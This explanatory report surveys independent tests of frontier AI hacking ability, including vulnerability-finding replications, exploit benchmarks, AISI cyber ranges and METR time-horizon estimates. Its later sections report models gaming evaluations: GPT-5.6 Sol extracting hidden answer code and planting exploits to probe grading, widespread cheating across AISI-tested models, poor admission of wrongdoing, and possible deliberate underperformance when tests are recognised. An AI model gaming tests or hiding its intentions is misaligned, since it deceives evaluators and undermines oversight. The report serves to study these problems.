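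Fort then ran GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's range, on the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings remained after the model filtered its own results. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 it was most confident about, with the help of coding assistants, and reported some of them. The maintainer responsible for the code confirmed at least one bug, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating a memory error that seems to be 26 years old. All of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the benchmark runs, cost less than $100 in model fees.

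This is much better evidence than Fort's first test, because nobody told the model where to look for the new bugs. But Fort didn't say how many of the hundreds of findings were false, and he left FreeBSD to decide how severe the memory error was.

In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a researcher who teaches courses on AI security work measured false alarms. The researcher ran Fort's program on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the flawed one, with two models small enough for a home computer. Neither model reported the known flaw the first time. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, marked 30 findings as valid. The researcher read all 30 and found that only one was a real defect, unrelated to the flaw Mythos had found.

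Missing the known flaw was mostly bad luck. Gemma found it in all 17 further attempts on that file, and the other model kept it in 11 of 14 reviews. The false alarms were a more persistent problem. At 30 findings for every 50 files, a scan of 35,000 files would produce 21,000 findings, though most of those files are probably less exposed to attackers than the network code in this test.

The researcher then had the model check whether an attacker could actually reach each supposed flaw, which cut the 30 findings to 5. The known flaw also passed this check, but the researcher had to add it separately because it wasn't among the original 30. The result is promising, but the search and the check together did not produce a short list that included the known flaw.

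| Test of the FreeBSD flaw | What the model received | Runs that found it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The flawed function, with some context | 20 of 20 | 13 of 19 runs on the repaired function |
| Semgrep | The whole file and a simple request | 2 of 40 | 35 of 40 runs named a different problem first |
| Fort, with his harness | The whole file | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file, counting only reports of this flaw |
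| clearbluejar, first runs | About 50 files, with Fort's harness | 0 of 2 | 29 of 30 findings, for the model whose list the researcher checked in full |

Niels Provos, who added the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, used his own harness to test that code with AI models. He describes the results in an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but didn't run anything to prove it. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 until it crashed a real OpenBSD system. He already knew about the flaw, so this shows only that an expert could get the result from a public model.

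Provos's later runs are more informative. He reports previously unknown flaws and significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In one of them, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old memory flaw without manual steering. Each investigation cost between $30 and $150. He hasn't named the projects because their maintainers are still working on fixes, so outsiders can't yet check his findings, just as they couldn't check most of Anthropic's in April.

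### One flaw in curl, hundreds in Firefox

Security firms without access to Mythos could test only rival models. Two software maintainers described what Mythos did to their code, and their accounts seem to contradict each other.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a tool for transferring data that he estimates is installed billions of times in phones, cars, televisions and servers. He signed up for access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation but never received it, so someone with access scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, according to a post he reproduced in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), on his blog. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth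 was an ordinary bug.

The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg was grateful for the report, but he saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the tools he had already used. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that its developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March. Mozilla credited 271 of the April fixes, all in Firefox 150, to Mythos. Outside researchers reported another 41 of the bugs. The other 111 divided roughly equally among bugs that Mythos found but Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs that other AI models found, and bugs that Mozilla found by methods such as fuzzing, which bombards a program with unusual inputs to make it fail.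 Mythos therefore accounted for about 308 of the 423, or 73%.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. It gives this rating to memory errors that a web page could trigger in normal use, and it generally doesn't build exploits to see whether an attacker could use them. It points out that one such bug usually isn't enough to take over Firefox. Mozilla's figures therefore support the claim that Mythos finds serious flaws, but don't show whether it can exploit them.

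Much of the difference between the two projects comes from size. Firefox has roughly a hundred times as much code as curl, so 271 flaws in Firefox works out to two or three in a project the size of curl.

Earlier checks explain more of the difference between the Firefox and curl results. Both projects had used fuzzing for years, but in the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, curl's developers had also used at least three AI tools, including AISLE's, which led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. Mozilla had tried older models, found they raised too many false alarms, and only began searching seriously with AI in February, when Anthropic sent it flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. In April, Firefox probably still had many flaws that a good AI tool could find easily, while curl's developers had already fixed most of theirs.

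The two scans also took very different amounts of work. Someone outside the project scanned curl for Stenberg. Mozilla's engineers built a harness around Firefox's own testing tools, ran it on many machines at once, and had the model write a test case to prove each bug. They built it with Opus 4.6 and then switched to Mythos. As Mozilla acknowledges, the April jump came from both a better model and a better harness. The harness makes it easy to swap models, so Mozilla could show how much of the improvement came from the model by running Opus 4.6 and Mythos on the same files with the same budget and publishing both totals.

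Nothing in Mozilla's post suggests that the bugs were trivial. Mozilla published the details of twelve reports much earlier than it normally would, including a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old one. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Praising a partner's product takes little effort, but a company is unlikely to spend that much of its engineers' time on worthless reports.

Curl still had many flaws after the Mythos scan. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a community effort after the scan led to a release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl, four of medium severity and fourteen of low. One had been there for 25 years, so it was probably in the code that Mythos scanned. By November, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, only one of them from the May scan. Mythos clearly missed a lot, though one scan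 takes far less effort than the hundreds of AI-assisted reports that other people sent in.

In early November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that his team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. He doesn't think Anthropic says which model the service uses, so this isn't a test of Mythos in particular.

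The curl case shows how much a false alarm rate depends on the definition. Of the 45 reports, 41 described real defects but only 5 described vulnerabilities, so the false alarm rate is 9% if any real defect counts as a success and 89% if only vulnerabilities do. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so it would have accepted more of the reports as vulnerabilities a year earlier. An outsider who hears that a model has a low false alarm rate should ask what counted as a correct report.

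### Exploits, and tests that rival models win

ExploitBench is the best outside test of how well models write exploits, and Anthropic also used it to compare Mythos with other models. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that the developers had already fixed, so it tests how well models exploit known flaws rather than find new ones. It tracks how far each model gets through 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any command.

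Mythos reached the top on 21 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on two. The Decoder gives their average scores as 9.90 and 5.51 out of 16, and says that Mythos had occasional human hints. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* also mentions human hints. But AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026) explains that these "nudges" are automatic reminders to keep working. Without the reminders, Mythos still scored 9.55 and GPT-5.5 scored 4.30.

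Neither luck nor the reminders can explain a gap of 21 to 2. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay hackers to report flaws, says that GPT-5.5 still got past V8's sandbox about half the time. But it could rarely turn this into full control.

Mythos was also expensive. AppSec Adventures reports that it typically cost about $220 per full exploit, while the cheapest full exploit by any model cost $14 and came from GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 might close some of the gap if it could spend as much on attempts as Mythos did. But $220 is a trivial price for a criminal to pay for a working attack on a browser engine.

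On other tests, GPT-5.5 looked much closer to Mythos. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them, so those tests couldn't show which model was better. Newer and harder tests, including ExploitBench, showed a large gap in the models' ability to write exploits. Critics who relied on the earlier scores therefore underestimated Mythos.

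XBOW, which makes AI agents for security testing, compared the models on a broader range of work. It tried Mythos both inside Anthropic's coding tool and in its own agents, because the tools around a model affect its results (XBOW, 2026). In *XBOW tests Anthropic's Mythos Preview for offensive security*, Mark0 describes Mythos as a significant advance, particularly at auditing source code, and reports 42% fewer false negatives, the flaws that a model overlooks. But Mythos needed outside tools to confirm its findings on live websites.

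The Decoder reports that when XBOW also took cost into account, it found that Mythos was "not best-in-class" on its benchmarks and that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. If that is right, someone with a fixed budget might do better without Mythos on many tasks.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), published in August, reported the most unflattering result for Mythos. It tested models on a common type of web flaw that lets users see other people's data by changing an identifier in their request. Human reviewers had labelled 144 real examples in the code. Mythos found 20, ranking 15th of 17 configurations. Claude Opus 4.7 found 69% more, and its reports were just as likely to be right.

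Semgrep didn't test the models under the same conditions. It could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once. An AI judge decided whether Mythos's findings were correct, while fixed matching rules decided for the other models. Semgrep also found that the same OpenAI model found 6.5 times as many flaws in one harness as in another, so the harness may explain Mythos's low score. The test also didn't cover memory errors, which most of Anthropic's examples depend on. The result is a good reason to doubt that Mythos is best at every kind of security work, but it casts little doubt on Mythos's exploits.

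### Rules for a fair replication

The people who ran these tests disagreed mostly because they had tested different things. Five rules would have prevented most of the confusion:

1. **Match the starting information.** If the developer's model searched a whole program, its rivals should too. A tester who supplies the right function, a hint or a prompt written after the flaw became public has done part of the work.
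2. **Count false alarms.** The test should include code without the flaw, and people should check all the findings or a random sample of them. A tool that reports everything will never miss anything.
3. **Match the budget.** Each model should get the same money, including the cost of the people who review its findings. Fort's $100 didn't include his own time or AISLE's experience.
4. **Test the same link in the claim.** Recognising a flaw doesn't show that a model can exploit it, and a model that is poor at finding flaws may still be excellent at exploiting them.
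5. **Choose the test cases before seeing any results.** Otherwise the choice can decide the winner.

The fifth rule is the easiest to break by accident. Two equally good models might each find 30% of the flaws in a program, but not all the same ones. If testers use only the flaws that the first model found, it scores 100% and the second scores about 30%. Every test based on Anthropic's showcased flaws has this bias in favour of Mythos.

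By contrast, Fort tested his harness on the OpenSSL flaw that the cheap models found most reliably among those AISLE had discovered, and he acknowledged that they missed some of the others completely. It would be better to name some programs in advance, wait for anyone to find and fix flaws in them, and then test every model on the versions from before the fixes. A hash commitment could show that the list of programs had not been changed afterward.

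A claim about marginal risk made in April has to be tested against the models available in April. If a public model catches up in August, the danger has spread, but that doesn't mean Anthropic exaggerated in April.

### Interests on the critics' side

Nearly everyone who tested these models was selling or promoting a related product. Fort's main conclusion was that the valuable part is the system around the model, which is what AISLE builds. Semgrep and XBOW also sell systems that can use many different models, and both advised customers not to rely on a single model. Vidoc Security, another vendor, reported reproducing, or at least making progress on, Anthropic's findings in five projects with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Provos was promoting his own free, open-source harness.

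Mozilla had reason to judge Mythos generously, because it had early access to the model and wants people to think Firefox is secure. Stenberg earns his living from curl and says he takes criticism of it personally, so he might prefer to believe that a famous model found little because the code is good.

Even so, several of the critics published results that weakened their own argument. Fort added the repaired-code test, which most of his models failed. Semgrep kept its own product out of its August tables. Fort and Semgrep also published their prompts or test files, which helped other people find the mistakes.

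### What the checks did to the claim

The checks weakened the idea that finding such flaws required Mythos. By the summer, cheap models had found old, previously unknown bugs in FreeBSD, people using other AI tools had found far more in curl than the Mythos scan did, and Provos had similar success with an open-weight model. Public models still produce many more false alarms unless someone builds a good harness, and no outsider has compared them with Mythos on equal terms. So Mythos may well be better at finding flaws, but its advantage seems to be in cost and convenience.

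These checks strengthened the claim that Mythos finds many serious flaws. Mozilla's developers had to fix the flaws, so they would have noticed if the reports were mostly wrong. The claim about exploits had the strongest support, because the next-best model on ExploitBench scored far lower.

Attackers often don't need an unknown flaw, because many people are slow to install updates and a published fix shows where the flaw was. The flaws in ExploitBench already have published fixes. A model that can turn such a fix into a working attack for a few hundred dollars would help criminals even if it never found a new flaw.

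Cheap discovery makes this worse, because each flaw a small model finds is another that a better model could exploit. Critics who cite Fort's results are right that withholding Mythos can't stop people from finding flaws. But this also means attackers already had cheap tools for finding them, so the results give little reason to worry less.

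## Tests by independent evaluators with access to the model

AISI and METR could test Mythos Preview directly, and they published results. Security firms that compared it with models already on sale mostly had to guess how Mythos would have done under the same conditions.

### AISI's test of Mythos Preview

AISI has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and has made its tasks harder as the models improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes its tests of Mythos in April 2026. Some of the tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI sorts these challenges by difficulty and has given them to many earlier models, so it could compare Mythos's results with theirs. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos succeeded on 73% of its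 attempts at the expert level.

Each of these challenges tests one skill, but a real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model.

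AISI made this attack easier than a real one. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending that network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had a way in, but couldn't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. This conclusion is more modest than Anthropic's, but the danger is still real because many organisations have weak defences.

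### What ten attempts can show

Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, or 30%, but any true success rate from about 7% to 65% fits that result reasonably well. This range is called a 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were 7%, Mythos would succeed three or more times in about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts. If it were 65%, three or fewer successes would be about equally rare.

An attacker may not care where in that range the true success rate is. At 7%, 50 attempts would have a 97% chance of producing at least one success, as long as nobody noticed the failed attempts and blocked further ones.

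The uncertainty matters more when we compare models. Opus 4.6 finished in none of its ten attempts, but a model that succeeds one time in four would fail all ten about 6% of the time. If Mythos and Opus 4.6 were equally good and had three successes between them in 20 attempts, Mythos would get all three about 10% of the time.

The average number of steps doesn't add much. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three runs, so its seven failures averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16. About four-fifths of the gap between the two models' averages comes from the three successful runs. This range alone gives only moderate evidence that Mythos was better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's Firefox test is much stronger evidence statistically, although Anthropic ran it itself.

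### A newer checkpoint and a rival

Weeks later, in May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never finished Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos in April.

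| Model | Range | Runs finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

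The rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI believes later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, even without a new release.

A test result describes only the version that the evaluator received. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners, so anyone who relied on the April results in May was underestimating what the partners had.

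GPT-5.5's result weakened the idea that Mythos was uniquely capable. AISI's results on this range don't distinguish GPT-5.5 from either version of Mythos, since the same 18% applies to the comparison between 3 and 6. Mythos was probably better at writing exploits, given its large lead on ExploitBench, but not clearly better at moving through a weakly defended network.

If GPT-5.5 can do much the same thing as Mythos, Anthropic is less likely to have invented or greatly exaggerated Mythos's ability. But if criminals could get the same help from GPT-5.5, withholding Mythos prevents less harm. How much less depends on whether OpenAI's safeguards stop the public version of GPT-5.5 from doing the tasks AISI gave it.

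### A harder range in December

The Last Ones was becoming too easy, so AISI built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, gives results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does secret commercial research. AISI deliberately left a way through The Last Ones but not through Zero Energy, which also has stronger defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped to build Zero Energy and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design.

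The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to take control of the research section and gave them no other help. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Even with so few runs, the confidence intervals for the success rates have lower ends of 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% for GPT-6 Astra.

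AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models beat it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI said its results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". More computing power, better software around the model or a human helper could improve them.

But several conditions made the network easier to attack than a real one:

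- AISI had software watching the machines, but no people or AI systems responding to attacks.
- AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections for passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked the latest security updates.
- A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start.

The result is a lower bound on what the models could do on this network, but not on what they could do to a company with a good security team. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* noted that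 the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

The setup mistake probably matters less than it seems. Real networks have mistakes too, and if GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position, the mistake doesn't explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded.

AISI's test also gives good independent support for OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level. A model can reach that level by carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets. In the test, the models had only a goal, attacked a hardened network and did original security research to get through it. The test doesn't completely confirm the claim, because the models began partly inside the network and nobody tried to stop them.

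*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private company that tests AI models, also shows that GPT-6 Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the hardest group, which Irregular calls Elite. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels may not be a good guide to what AI models find difficult.

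Infosecurity Magazine wrote that AISI's results show that the two Astra models are far more capable than Mythos at finding attack paths. They may be, but AISI had tested Mythos on easier ranges and hadn't reported testing it on Zero Energy. In its December post, AISI said only that it expected to test other companies' models in future.

### When the yardstick runs out

METR tests AI models on a broader range of software tasks than hacking. It times human experts on the tasks, then gives the same tasks to the models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR expects a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

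METR estimated that an early version of Mythos had a horizon, the task length at which a model fails half the time, of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data, and the shape of the success-rate curve there is mostly a guess.

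METR's interval for Mythos is very wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every four months, as recent estimates suggest, that range covers about 11 months of progress. The estimate for Opus 4.6, roughly 11 or 12 hours, falls inside it. METR's figure therefore fits both the view that Mythos was a modest improvement and the view that it was far ahead of everything else, so it gives an outsider little reason to favor either one.

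Other researchers have found METR's trend more reliable than its individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, could make a horizon 2.3 times too high or too low, so a model that METR put at 16 hours could have a horizon as low as 7 or as high as 37.

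Time horizons can mislead too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

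METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. So a model can be very good at tasks that a computer can mark and still be poor at work that needs judgement, and an attacker may need judgement too.

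### How one model got three scores

A result can also depend on what the evaluator counts as success. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its early submissions to find out how METR would mark its work.

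METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results in two other ways:

| What METR did with the cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range METR trusts |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if the figure doubles every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. The highest would put it far above both.

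How to score cheating depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to use the model for programming should count it as failure, while someone worried about hacking should look at what the cheating involved, because breaking into a marking system takes some of the same skills as breaking into other systems. But finding a hole in METR's test doesn't show that a model can do seven weeks of engineering work, so the 270-hour figure is probably far too high.

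METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model wasn't significantly better than its rivals at software and research, and that it couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but anyone who treats it as fully independent of OpenAI's evidence would count some of that evidence twice.

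*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested cheated in some of their 475 runs each. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. With this many runs, the interval for Mythos is about 6% to 11%, much narrower than the one from ten attempts at a cyber range, but still too wide to show that Mythos cheats less than Opus 4.7.

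Readers of a score should ask whether the evaluator looked for cheating and how it dealt with it. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and human reviewers to detect cheating. For Zero Energy, AISI ran the models without internet access so they couldn't search the web for answers.

### What makes a test independent and informative

An evaluation's independence depends partly on who chose the tasks. A developer that chooses the tasks can pick ones that make its model look dangerous or safe, whichever it prefers. AISI and METR choose or build their own. METR also tunes its setup on one small set of tasks and then measures the model on another, so that it doesn't accidentally tailor the setup to the tasks it scores.

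**The version tested** and its safeguards also matter. AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. That is the right choice for judging what a model is capable of, which is what a danger claim is about, and what a thief could do with a stolen copy. These tests show little about what an ordinary customer could do. A claim that a product is safe needs a test with the safeguards on, ideally one in which skilled people try to get around them.

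An evaluator's limits on time and money can also change the result. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. An evaluator who stopped every run after 24 hours would have recorded at least half of these successes as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were 15.4 hours and $168, so the same rule would have shown a large gap between the two models, although both succeeded every time.

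Evaluators are often short of time. METR says that measuring one model usually takes at least one to two weeks, and that it skips some models because it doesn't have the staff to test them all. Its results page, last updated in May, lists GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a figure. A missing figure doesn't mean that a model did badly or that its developer is hiding something.

**Access to the inside of the model or the company** can reveal things that a test score can't. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR:

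- the final model, and a "railfree" version that presumably lacked the usual safeguards
- the model's raw reasoning, the notes it writes to itself while working
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding software
- answers to a questionnaire about risks

Information from OpenAI helped METR get better performance from the model and catch it cheating. But some of that information is OpenAI's own statements, which METR may not be able to check.

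Anthropic gave METR much more access in the autumn. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewing staff, to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

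The most familiar worry is that an evaluator paid by developers has a reason not to upset them. AISI is part of the British government, and METR is a non-profit that asks for donations. But a developer can have power over an evaluator without paying it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the access that AISI, METR and similar groups get before a model's release as voluntary. A developer that dislikes a report could refuse access next time, and that possibility might make evaluators cautious even without an explicit threat.

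**Who can stop publication** is easier to check, because METR publishes its terms. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that it didn't change any conclusions because of the review. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the report as robust oversight. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes the same approval requirement.

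The terms of METR's work at Anthropic were better in one important way. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers can therefore tell how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the removed evidence themselves.

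A developer's power to block an evaluator's whole report is less harmful than a power to edit it. If the evaluator is honest, a published reassuring report is just as trustworthy even when the developer blocks every alarming one, because the developer had no hand in what it says. However, a missing report may be one that the developer blocked. If the developer can also change the wording, a published report may itself be misleading. For claims that a model is dangerous, the incentives may be reversed, because a company that benefits from alarm would happily approve an alarming report.

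The US government has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. The Decoder reported in May that the US government was already testing Mythos. Such tests can help officials decide what to do, but they help outsiders only if somebody publishes the results.

### Why a failed test proves less

A model that breaks into a difficult system in a fair test has shown that it can, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have brought it out. Suppose half of all models with a dangerous skill fail a particular test because the evaluator didn't bring the skill out, while models without the skill pass only 1% of the time. An outsider who initially thinks a model is 50% likely to have the skill should raise that to 98% if the model passes, but lower it only to 34% if it fails.

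In April, Mythos couldn't finish the Cooling Tower range. AISI warned against concluding from this that Mythos was no threat to industrial systems, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office-computer parts of the range and never really faced the industrial ones. A month later, a newer checkpoint finished the range three times.

A run of failures is also weak evidence of safety when attackers can keep trying. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, but an attacker who can make 50 attempts with it would almost certainly succeed.

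A larger budget can also turn failure into success. On The Last Ones, Mythos was still making progress as it approached AISI's token limit. A failure on a limited test is best read as a failure with that amount of help and money.

A pass is strong evidence only if the evaluator ruled out cheating and leaked answers. If models without the skill passed 10% of the time instead of 1%, a pass would raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the model has the skill from 50% to 83%, not 98%. A failure can also be informative if the test gave the model ample opportunity to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are good evidence that it is worse than the Astra models at this kind of attack, because AISI gave all three models the same task and both Astra models always succeeded.

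A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and more difficult tests don't solve this. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. Testers couldn't tell from a score alone whether a model did badly on purpose or couldn't do the task. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, but not that it has no hidden aims or isn't deceiving its testers.

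Evaluators can look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review the reasoning of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, and judged that this was unlikely. The method works only if the developer shares the raw reasoning and the reasoning is honest. METR thinks it helps if a developer doesn't train a model on whether its reasoning looks good, because that could teach the model to hide its intentions.

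Evaluators can't rely only on asking a model about its own behavior. In AISI's tests, models that had cheated admitted less than half the time that this was wrong, according to Constantin.

Sol's cheating was fairly obvious and OpenAI had reported other incidents, so METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid getting caught. This reasoning makes sense only if the evaluator has some other way to tell a well-behaved model from one that is careful not to get caught. Otherwise both good and bad behaviour would be grounds for concern, and no test could reassure anyone.

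Evaluators may be able to detect deception by looking inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which researchers trained simple detectors on a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works. The detectors caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The researchers had set up these cases, so the detectors might do worse on a model that deceives in a way nobody has thought of. The detectors also require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators don't usually get.

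## Claims that a danger cannot be ruled out

A test that finds no dangerous ability does little to prove that the model lacks one, so developers sometimes announce that they can't rule a danger out. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, and a year earlier it rated ChatGPT agent "High" in biology as a precaution. Such statements can be honest but hard to interpret, because they depend on how the developer handles uncertainty as well as on what the model can do.

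### How scores become a rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company uses test results to rate a model. OpenAI runs automated tests, and for each one it sets beforehand an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that a model may have a dangerous ability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. OpenAI's top management then accepts or rejects the committee's recommendations.

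The committee bases its rating on the scores, how reliable the tests were and whatever other evidence it has, so two careful committees could see the same scores and give different ratings.

In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is rated Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the whole process without people. If a model is rated Critical, the April 2025 version of the framework commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

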